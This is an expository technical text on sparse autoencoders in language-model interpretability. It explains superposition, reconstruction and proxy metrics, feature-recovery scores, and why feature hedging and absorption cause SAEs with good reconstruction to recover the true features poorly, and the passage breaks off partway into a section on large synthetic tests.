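# Reconstruction, Proxy Scores and True Feature Recovery in Interpretability

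## Sparse autoencoders and the three ways they are scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger network, usually a language model, to split those signals into parts that a person can understand. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The same work reports that by mid-2024 SAEs had made it possible to extract features from models with billions of parameters. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in Arabic script.

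The purpose of an SAE is to find the features that a model uses. Nobody has a list of those features for a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's output directly. They rely on substitutes, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the model's activations or how well a second language model can explain the SAE's units. These substitutes are useful for judging feature recovery only if they rise when an SAE finds more of the true features, and they often don't in experiments where the researchers put the features in themselves.

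### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer before it predicts the next token. For one token at one layer, the activations form a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model. Its $d$ is 512 in the residual stream, the channel that carries information from layer to layer. In some other layers, each entry is the output of a single unit, called a neuron.

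Reading the network one neuron at a time, the simplest approach, mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations rather than its own neuron. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. Because these directions overlap a little,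 they interfere with each other, and one active feature looks like faint activity in others.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active much of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

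The pentagon shows why superposition needs sparsity. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature fires at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, a false signal that a threshold can remove. But when the two features on either side of a third fire together, their sum points along the third's direction with length 0.62. No threshold can separate this from the third feature firing alone at strength 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely fire together in this way. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

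Written out, the hypothesis is that

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i f_i, \qquad N > d,$$

where the $f_i$ are the directions of the ground-truth features and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero on any one input. The full set of directions is a dictionary, and finding it from examples of $x$ alone is the problem of sparse dictionary learning, which is older than language models.

The superposition hypothesis is well supported in toy networks but much less certain elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear how far their results would generalise. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss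 falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

### The autoencoder and its variants

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activation vector into a longer and mostly empty list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give,

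$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{L} z_j d_j .$$

Each entry $z_j$ is a latent. The encoder determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the vector $d_j$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

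Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty $S$ on having many or large active latents, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. No term in this loss refers to the ground-truth features. If the $d_j$ end up matching the $f_i$, they do so as a by-product.

Most SAE variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. The standard version, the L1 or ReLU SAE, uses ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) for $\sigma$ and the sum of the latents' activations for $S$. Penalizing this sum also causes shrinkage, meaning that it lowers the activations of latents that should fire. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues needs no penalty because its encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to the whole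 batch instead of each input, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones while the average stays the same. In the JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, a latent fires only above a learned threshold, and the penalty is applied directly to the number of active latents.

The remaining two variants change more than the sparsity rule. A Matryoshka SAE sums the losses of several nested SAEs, made of the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$ and so on. This pushes common, general concepts into the early latents. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It repeatedly picks the latent whose decoder direction best fits what remains of the activation vector and subtracts that latent's contribution.

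### Scoring the reconstruction

The oldest family of scores asks how much the SAE loses when it rebuilds the activations. Squared error alone is hard to read, because its size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers compare it with the error of a trivial guess. Explained variance does this:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}.$$

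Explained variance is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It means little without L0, the average number of latents active on one input, because using more active latents makes reconstruction easier. Papers therefore compare SAEs at equal L0 or plot explained variance against L0. Gao and colleagues caution that comparing squared error across SAEs with different total numbers of latents is also unfair, since a wider SAE has an easier task.

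A reconstruction can be close in squared error and still miss the small part of the vector that the model's prediction depends on. Loss recovered tests for this by putting $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ inside the running model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary next-token loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activations altogether.

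This test is lenient because the zeros raise the loss so much that a reconstruction can score close to 1 and still seriously reduce the model's capability. Suppose the ordinary loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 11.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2. The SAE then recovers 97.5% of the loss, even though an increase of 0.2 can make a language model much worse. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2% on GPT-4 by this measure, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

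### Scoring the latents by explanation and by task

Reconstruction scores measure the SAE as a whole, not individual latents. Automated interpretability tries to measure whether a latent has a meaning that someone can state. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short explanation. The model then uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual firing. One latent with the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. Another, with the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its explanation did not help predict when it fires. Later benchmarks score the predictions in other ways, such as by the accuracy of yes-or-no guesses.

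Task scores measure how useful the latents are for specific tasks. In sparse probing, an evaluator takes a labelled concept such as sentiment, finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. In editing tasks, the evaluator changes some latents and checks the model's answers. For example, after an edit that places Paris in Japan, the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French.

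These are all proxy metrics, and so is explained variance when it is used as evidence about features. Each measures something useful, but a latent can score well on all of them without corresponding to any direction the model uses. For example, it may fire on a category that an evaluator recognises but the model does not use.

### Scoring feature recovery

Where experimenters build the data themselves, they know the directions $f_i$ and the inputs on which each feature fires, and they can measure recovery directly. The simplest measure looks, for each ground-truth feature, for the closest latent:

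$$\text{best cosine}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, d_j\rangle}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Mean max cosine similarity is the average of each feature's highest cosine similarity. The metric dates from Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early test of sparse autoencoders on artificial data.

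One latent can be the closest match for several features at once, and the average then counts it several times. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules this out by pairing latents with features one to one. With all vectors scaled to length 1,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\langle f_i, d_j\rangle|,$$

where $M$ is the pairing that makes the total as large as possible; a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds it. Despite the name, the quantity is an average of absolute cosines.

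Both measures look only at directions, and a latent can have the right direction and fire at the wrong times. Latent F1 covers the firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature its direction matches best. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings on which the feature is really present, its recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which it fires, and

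$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score for the SAE is the mean over latents.

A small invented case shows how the measures come apart. Take three perpendicular features and three latents with the following cosine similarities.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Latent B | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Latent C | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Latent A matches feature 1, latent C nearly matches it too, and latent B is a blend of features 2 and 3. The best cosines for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.80. For the MCC, the pairing with the largest total is A with feature 1, B with feature 3 and C with feature 2, which gives $(1.00 + 0.60 + 0.28)/3 \approx 0.63$. The MCC is lower than the mean because it can pair latent B with only one feature.

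Now suppose that each feature fires on ten inputs, and no two features fire on the same input. Latent A fires on exactly the ten inputs with feature 1, so its F1 is 1. Latent C fires on five of those ten, which gives it perfect precision, a recall of one half and an F1 of 0.67. Latent B fires on all twenty inputs that contain feature 2 or feature 3. For feature 2, it has perfect recall and a precision of one half, so its F1 is also 0.67. The mean F1 is 0.78, even though no latent detects feature 3 in particular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. Here it is two thirds.

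### Comparing two scores by rank

To find out whether a proxy tracks recovery, researchers train many SAEs, compute both scores for each and ask whether the two scores put the SAEs in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. It replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks, which without ties reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{s} \delta_s^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

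where $n$ is the number of SAEs and $\delta_s$ the difference between the two ranks of SAE $s$. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and a value near 0 means that one ranking gives little guide to the other.

Suppose four SAEs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by explained variance and 2, 1, 4, 3 by MCC. Each $\delta_s$ is 1 or −1, so the squares add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Of the 24 possible orders of four items, 5 give 0.6 or more, so a random order would do so about one time in five. Rank correlations therefore need a fair number of SAEs. They also ignore the size of the differences between scores, which suits scores in different units but gives a trivial gap between two SAEs the same weight as a large one.

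### Why reconstruction stands in for recovery

None of the recovery formulas works on a real language model, because each needs the $f_i$ as an input and they are unknown. More labelling would not supply them, because the definition of a feature is itself unsettled. Elhage and colleagues weighed three working definitions and committed to none, and Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are actually composed of features or features are only a convenient description. Gao and colleagues checked their SAEs against 61 labelled classification datasets, but noted that such a check relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single, easily measured quantity to judge whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory, so toy models with known answers were crucial to their early progress.

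Researchers use reconstruction anyway because they assume that if only a few latents may fire at a time, any misalignment with the true directions should badly damage the reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption in order to test it. The geometry makes it plausible. If a single feature is active and the nearest latent has cosine similarity $c$ with it, the best reconstruction from that latent alone leaves $1 - c^2$ of the squared length unexplained, which is 36% at $c = 0.8$. A second latent could correct part of the error, but if L0 equals the number of active features, using an extra latent for one feature leaves one fewer for the others. So the dictionary with the best reconstruction at that L0 should be the true one.

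Early evidence supported this. Researchers at Conjecture generated artificial activations from twice as many features as dimensions and trained L1 SAEs on them. The decoder directions came out close to the true features over almost a tenfold range of penalty strengths and with dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. The researchers had half expected the SAEs to reconstruct the activations well but learn the wrong directions. Cunningham and colleagues cited this result, along with a proof for L1 penalties, when they applied the method to language models.

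The same experiment also showed when the assumption fails. With too weak a penalty, Conjecture's SAEs reached low reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly, since many active latents can reconstruct almost any activation vector. Too many latents in total cause a similar failure. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which has a latent for every possible activation vector. It reconstructs perfectly but reveals no structure. SAEs on real models lie between a small toy dictionary and that extreme. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, for example, have 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 fire on a typical input. Nobody can tell from the model whether this is sparse enough for the assumption to hold. The argument also requires that an SAE with exactly the true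 directions reconstruct at least as well as any other SAE of the same width and L0.

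## Why a correct dictionary can lose on reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with the true feature directions can reconstruct worse than one with wrong directions, even on very simple artificial data. This happens when the SAE's L0 is lower than the true L0, their term for the average number of features active on an input.

### A toy model with a known answer

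Their main toy model has 50 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with perpendicular directions, so superposition does not make the task harder. Each input is the sum of the features that fire on it. The most common feature fires on about a third of inputs and the rarest on one in twenty. A random correlation matrix makes some pairs of features fire together more often than chance and others less often. The true L0 is 11.

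Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on this data, because BatchTopK let them set L0 directly. With L0 at 11, the SAE learned all the features exactly. With L0 at 18, some latents mixed several features, though many were still correct. With L0 at 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

They then built an oracle, an SAE whose encoder and decoder consist of the true feature directions, and limited it to the same L0 of 5. On 100,000 inputs, the oracle had a mean squared error of 4.88, 79% larger than the trained SAE's 2.73, even though every direction in the trained SAE was wrong.

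The same thing happened at the other values of L0 below 11. With L0 at 1, the trained latents hardly resembled the features but still reconstructed the inputs better than the oracle. On the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0, a method that found the true dictionary would therefore look worse wherever L0 was too low.

A second experiment rules out bad luck in training. It uses five features that each fire on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2, and the first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. L0 can be fractional because BatchTopK only fixes the average number of active latents per input. The SAE moved away from the correct solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4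 instead, they gained a negative component.

Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". Their toy models have few features, but the same effects appear in synthetic models with far more.

### Why the error falls when a latent leaves its feature

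The following calculation does not come from the paper. It shows the cause in the smallest possible case. Take two perpendicular features $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1 that fire at strength 1, and an SAE with one latent and no biases. The latent ought to represent $f_1$. Suppose that its direction leans towards $f_2$ by an angle $t$:

$$d(t) = \cos t\, f_1 + \sin t\, f_2 .$$

Both features fire together with probability $q$, and $f_1$ fires alone with probability $r$. If $f_2$ ever fires alone, the latent stays silent, so those inputs add the same error at every angle and drop out of the comparison. The best reconstruction of an input $x$ from a single direction is its projection onto that direction, which leaves an error of $\lVert x\rVert^2 - \langle x, d\rangle^2$. When both features fire, this is $2 - (\cos t + \sin t)^2 = 1 - \sin 2t$. When $f_1$ fires alone, it is $1 - \cos^2 t = \sin^2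 t$. The expected error and its slope are therefore

$$E(t) = q\,(1 - \sin 2t) + r \sin^2 t, \qquad E'(t) = -2q\cos 2t + r \sin 2t .$$

At $t = 0$, where the latent is exactly right, the slope is $-2q$. This is negative if the two features ever fire together. For a small angle, leaning saves about $2qt$ on the inputs with both features and costs only about $rt^2$ on the inputs with $f_1$ alone, so a small enough lean always pays. The best angle is where the slope is zero:

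$$\tan 2t = \frac{2q}{r}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $r = 0.4$, the best angle is about 13 degrees, and the error falls from 0.100 to about 0.076. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with $f_1$ and 0.23 with $f_2$. It would still pass as a match for $f_1$, even though it wrongly includes some of $f_2$.

A limit on L0 has the same effect as a shortage of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyse an SAE that has a latent for each of the two features but may use only one at a time. When both features fire, one latent has to represent both, and the error depends on its direction as it does above. With $q = r = 0.4$, they find that a latent mixing $f_1$ and $f_2$ in a 6 to 4 ratio cuts the expected error from 0.4 to 0.154. They also prove a general version for a TopK SAE with any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs have more than $k$ active features, the true dictionary is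 not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

The proofs and the experiments do not quite agree. The proofs need only that two features sometimes fire together, yet in the five-feature model the latents did not mix at all when the correlation was zero. The likely reason is that the proofs leave out the SAE's biases. Add a decoder bias to the two-feature example. While the latent equals $f_1$, the best bias along $f_2$ is $P(f_2)$, the feature's average value, and the slope at $t = 0$ becomes

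$$-2\,\big[P(f_1, f_2) - P(f_1)P(f_2)\big],$$

which is minus twice the covariance of the two features. Independent features then exert no pull. If the features tend to avoid each other, the slope is positive and the latent leans away from $f_2$, as in the experiment with negative correlations. So for an SAE with biases, the cause of mixing is correlation, and firing together by chance is harmless. This is little comfort for language models, where few pairs of features are likely to be exactly independent.

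### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to look for it in the decoder. If a common feature leaks into many latents, those latents all share a component and are no longer perpendicular to each other. Two latents that contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of the same extra feature have a cosine similarity of $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ where it should be 0. The proposed measure is the average over all pairs of latents:

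$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{L}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

The procedure is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and choose the L0 with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0, 11, and the minimum stayed roughly there when the experimenters squeezed the features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. The right L0 also depends on the width of the SAE. For SAEs with only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once.

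They repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using SAEs with 32,768 latents. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 near that value also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Most open SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, most of the SAEs that researchers download mix correlated features.

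The estimate is much less certain than the toy result. It depends on the agreement of two proxy metrics and assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a model gives related concepts similar directions, even a correct dictionary would have a raised $c_{\text{dec}}$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, because some of their Gemma latents looked cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others looked worse.

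### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had already described this kind of mixing, which it calls feature hedging, in SAEs with too few latents. When an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated feature, it lowers its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second feature into the first one's latent.

Their simplest experiments use two features and one latent. When the features fired independently, the latent matched $f_1$ exactly, and the decoder bias contained $f_2$ scaled by 0.2, the probability that $f_2$ fires. This is what the covariance formula predicts. They then let $f_2$ fire only when $f_1$ did, on one in five of those inputs. Here $r$ is four times $q$, as in the calculation above, which predicts a latent whose component along $f_2$ is 0.24 times its component along $f_1$. They measured about a quarter.

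A stronger sparsity penalty helps only in some cases. If $f_2$ can also fire without $f_1$, a latent that mixes in a positive amount of $f_2$ fires on more inputs, so the penalty discourages the mixture. In one experiment, a high penalty removed it. But if $f_2$ fires only alongside $f_1$, or if the mixture is negative, the latent doesn't fire any more often than it should, so the penalty doesn't discourage the mixture. When the features were merely correlated, adding a second latent gave the SAE one per feature, and it learned both correctly.

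To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues took a trained SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. For comparison, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. An old latent that contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions had shifted within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the figure for 64 random directions. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the shift was largest at widths of 4,096 latents and below. It was smaller in wider SAEs but still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

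In one experiment, a single latent added to another SAE fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank most fired on "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This is the pattern expected from hedging. The overall measure is less direct because it counts any movement in the new latents' directions, including movement towards them. Nobody knows how much of that movement brings the old latents closer to features the model uses.

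### Feature absorption

Extra width and a higher L0 both reduce hedging, but an SAE with a latent for every feature can still fail in a different way when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" (the child) never fires without a feature for "starts with S" (the parent). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that the SAE can then use fewer active latents than the correct dictionary by adding the parent's direction to the child's latent and keeping the parent's latent off whenever the child fires. They call this feature absorption.

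Their proof uses two perpendicular features, the parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. The parent's latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_1$. The child's latent has the encoder direction $f_2$ and the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When the parent fires alone, only its own latent fires, and the reconstruction is $f_1$. When both fire, the latents take the values $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

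$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 .$$

The reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$, but the L1 penalty is proportional to $p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that the parent and child both fire and $p_{10}$ is the probability that the parent fires alone. The penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, which is complete absorption. The table compares the two extremes for a parent that fires on 25% of inputs and a child that fires on 5%.

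| | Correct dictionary ($\delta = 0$) | Full absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on "short" | Parent and child | Child only |
| Direction of the child's latent | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The absorbing dictionary is strictly better on a plot of error against L0 but worse on the recovery measures. The child's latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the child feature. The parent's latent has the right direction but doesn't fire on a fifth of the parent's occurrences, which gives it an F1 of 0.89.

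The result also holds if the child's decoder direction is kept at length 1, as is usual in SAEs, instead of growing longer as it does in this construction. The child's latent then has to fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a penalty of about 0.27, still below the correct dictionary's 0.30. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove the general result for directions of length 1. They also show that a TopK limit creates the same pressure, because absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature. To counter this, they propose an extra penalty, computed over a batch of inputs, on latents that have similar directions and fire together.

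Trained SAEs do learn the solution with the lower loss. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them exactly. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and left the two unrelated features intact. Varying the parent's strength produced partial absorption, in which the parent's latent still fired on some of the shared inputs, but only weakly. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy, since a weaker form also appeared when the child fired without the parent 5% of the time.

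They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with 12 features and an L0 of 2. But the firing probabilities they give add up to a true L0 of about 2.1, so this test doesn't show whether a BatchTopK SAE still absorbs when its L0 is exactly right.

### Absorption in language models

To test real SAEs, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues needed a parent feature with a known answer for every token, so they chose a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the first letter, a task it does well, and trained a linear probe for each letter. Each probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, gave them a direction to compare with the SAE latents. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a large open collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models.

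In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

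They then tested whether the model uses this component. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters sharply, and far more than setting any other latent to zero did. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the absorbed component affects the model's answer. A person who looked only at examples where latent 6510 fires would miss the problem, since all those examples fit the explanation.

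They turned this into an absorption rate. Among the tokens that the probe correctly assigns to a letter, it is the share on which every main latent for that letter is inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with lower L0. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

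The measured absorption rate probably understates the problem, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token and changing the original token has little effect. First letters are also an unusually clean hierarchy. The experiments show that absorption happens in real SAEs, but they don't give a rate for features in general.

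The first-letter results also complicate the search for a correct L0. In the first half of Gemma-2-2B, the best first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50, and in the second half from SAEs with an L0 of 50 to 100. Both ranges are well below the 200 that $c_{\text{dec}}$ suggests for the same model, though differences in SAE type and width may account for part of the gap. The best L0 also varied by letter within the first-letter experiments, and a rare letter such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available, so there may be no single L0 that suits every feature.

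Width creates a similar conflict, because a narrower SAE absorbs less and hedges more. A Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by requiring its first few latents to reconstruct the input without the rest, but those latents are in effect a narrow SAE, so they hedge. *Feature Hedging* gives each nested level its own weight in the loss so that the two errors partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, reducing the weight of the inner levels improved several benchmark scores, but absorption and hedging both remained.

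### What dictionary learning theory guarantees

Mathematicians asked when a loss function identifies the true dictionary well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, consider data that some true dictionary and sparse coefficients generated exactly. Among all dictionaries $D$ with columns of length 1, and all coefficients $z_n$ that reproduce the data, they look for the smallest total:

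$$\min_{D,\,z} \sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D z_n = x_n .$$

They prove that the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum of this problem if there are exactly as many features as dimensions and the features overlap little. The proof also assumes that each feature fires at random, independently of the others, with a strength drawn from a normal distribution, and that the number of samples is at least a constant times $K \log K$, where $K$ is the number of features. The order and signs of the directions remain undetermined.

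Later work made the trade-off between overlap and sparsity more precise. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different features. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of $l_1$-minimization Dictionary Learning*, show that the true dictionary can remain a local minimum with up to about $1/\mu^2$ features active on average, ignoring constants. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, work out the case where every pair of features overlaps equally and $s$ of the $K$ features are active. The condition is then

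$$\mu\sqrt{s} < \frac{K-s}{K-1}.$$

With 1,000 features and 100 active at once, $\mu$ has to stay below about 0.09. If the coefficients can't be negative, as in most SAEs, the condition is much weaker, and with very many features any $\mu$ below 1 is enough.

Nearly all the toy models in this section use perpendicular features with $\mu = 0$, so they satisfy the overlap condition as well as any data could, but they fail other conditions. The theorems are about minimising the coefficients while reconstructing the data exactly, whereas an SAE with a fixed L0 minimises the error while limiting the coefficients. If the SAE's L0 is below the true L0, the true dictionary cannot reproduce the data exactly, so the theorems don't apply. They don't apply to an SAE with fewer latents than features either, for the same reason.

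Absorption is a more serious problem for the theory because it occurs even when the reconstruction is exact and every feature has a latent. It violates only the independence condition. Both dictionaries in the table reproduce the data perfectly, but the wrong one has the smaller total, so even the classical problem has the wrong solution. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) notes that sparse coefficients alone are not enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum. Changing an SAE's L0 or width does not make the features independent, because the dependence between "short" and starting with S is in the data.

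These theorems also assume equal numbers of features and dimensions, but superposition means there are more features than dimensions. Even when the true dictionary is known, a classical result guarantees that minimising the total finds the right coefficients only if at most $1/(2\mu)$ features are active, where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two features. In the 40-dimensional version of the 50-feature model, a standard geometric bound shows that $\mu$ is at least 0.071. The guarantee therefore covers at most 7 active features, but the model has 11 on average. Recovery can still succeed with more than 7, but it isn't guaranteed.

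Finally, a local minimum is useful only if training starts near enough to reach it. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually during training and ended at the correct value of 11 each time. The SAE learned the right features when L0 decreased from 20, but when L0 increased from 2, many latents were still wrong at the end, even though the true dictionary would have reconstructed the data better by then. They conclude that training should approach the right L0 from above.

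## Large synthetic tests: high reconstruction, low recovery

The toy models discussed so far have at most fifty features, and each isolates one cause of error. In 2026, two groups tested SAEs on artificial data with thousands of known features, which is closer to the scale of a language model. Both found SAEs that reconstruct the data well but recover its features poorly. They disagree about how poor recovery is and which type of SAE does best, partly because they built their data differently.

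### Independent features in a crowded space

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features fired on each input, independently of one another. They trained four types of SAE (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and gave each one the right number of latents and the right L0, which nobody knows for a language model. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Chance would not produce such a match, because the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.36.

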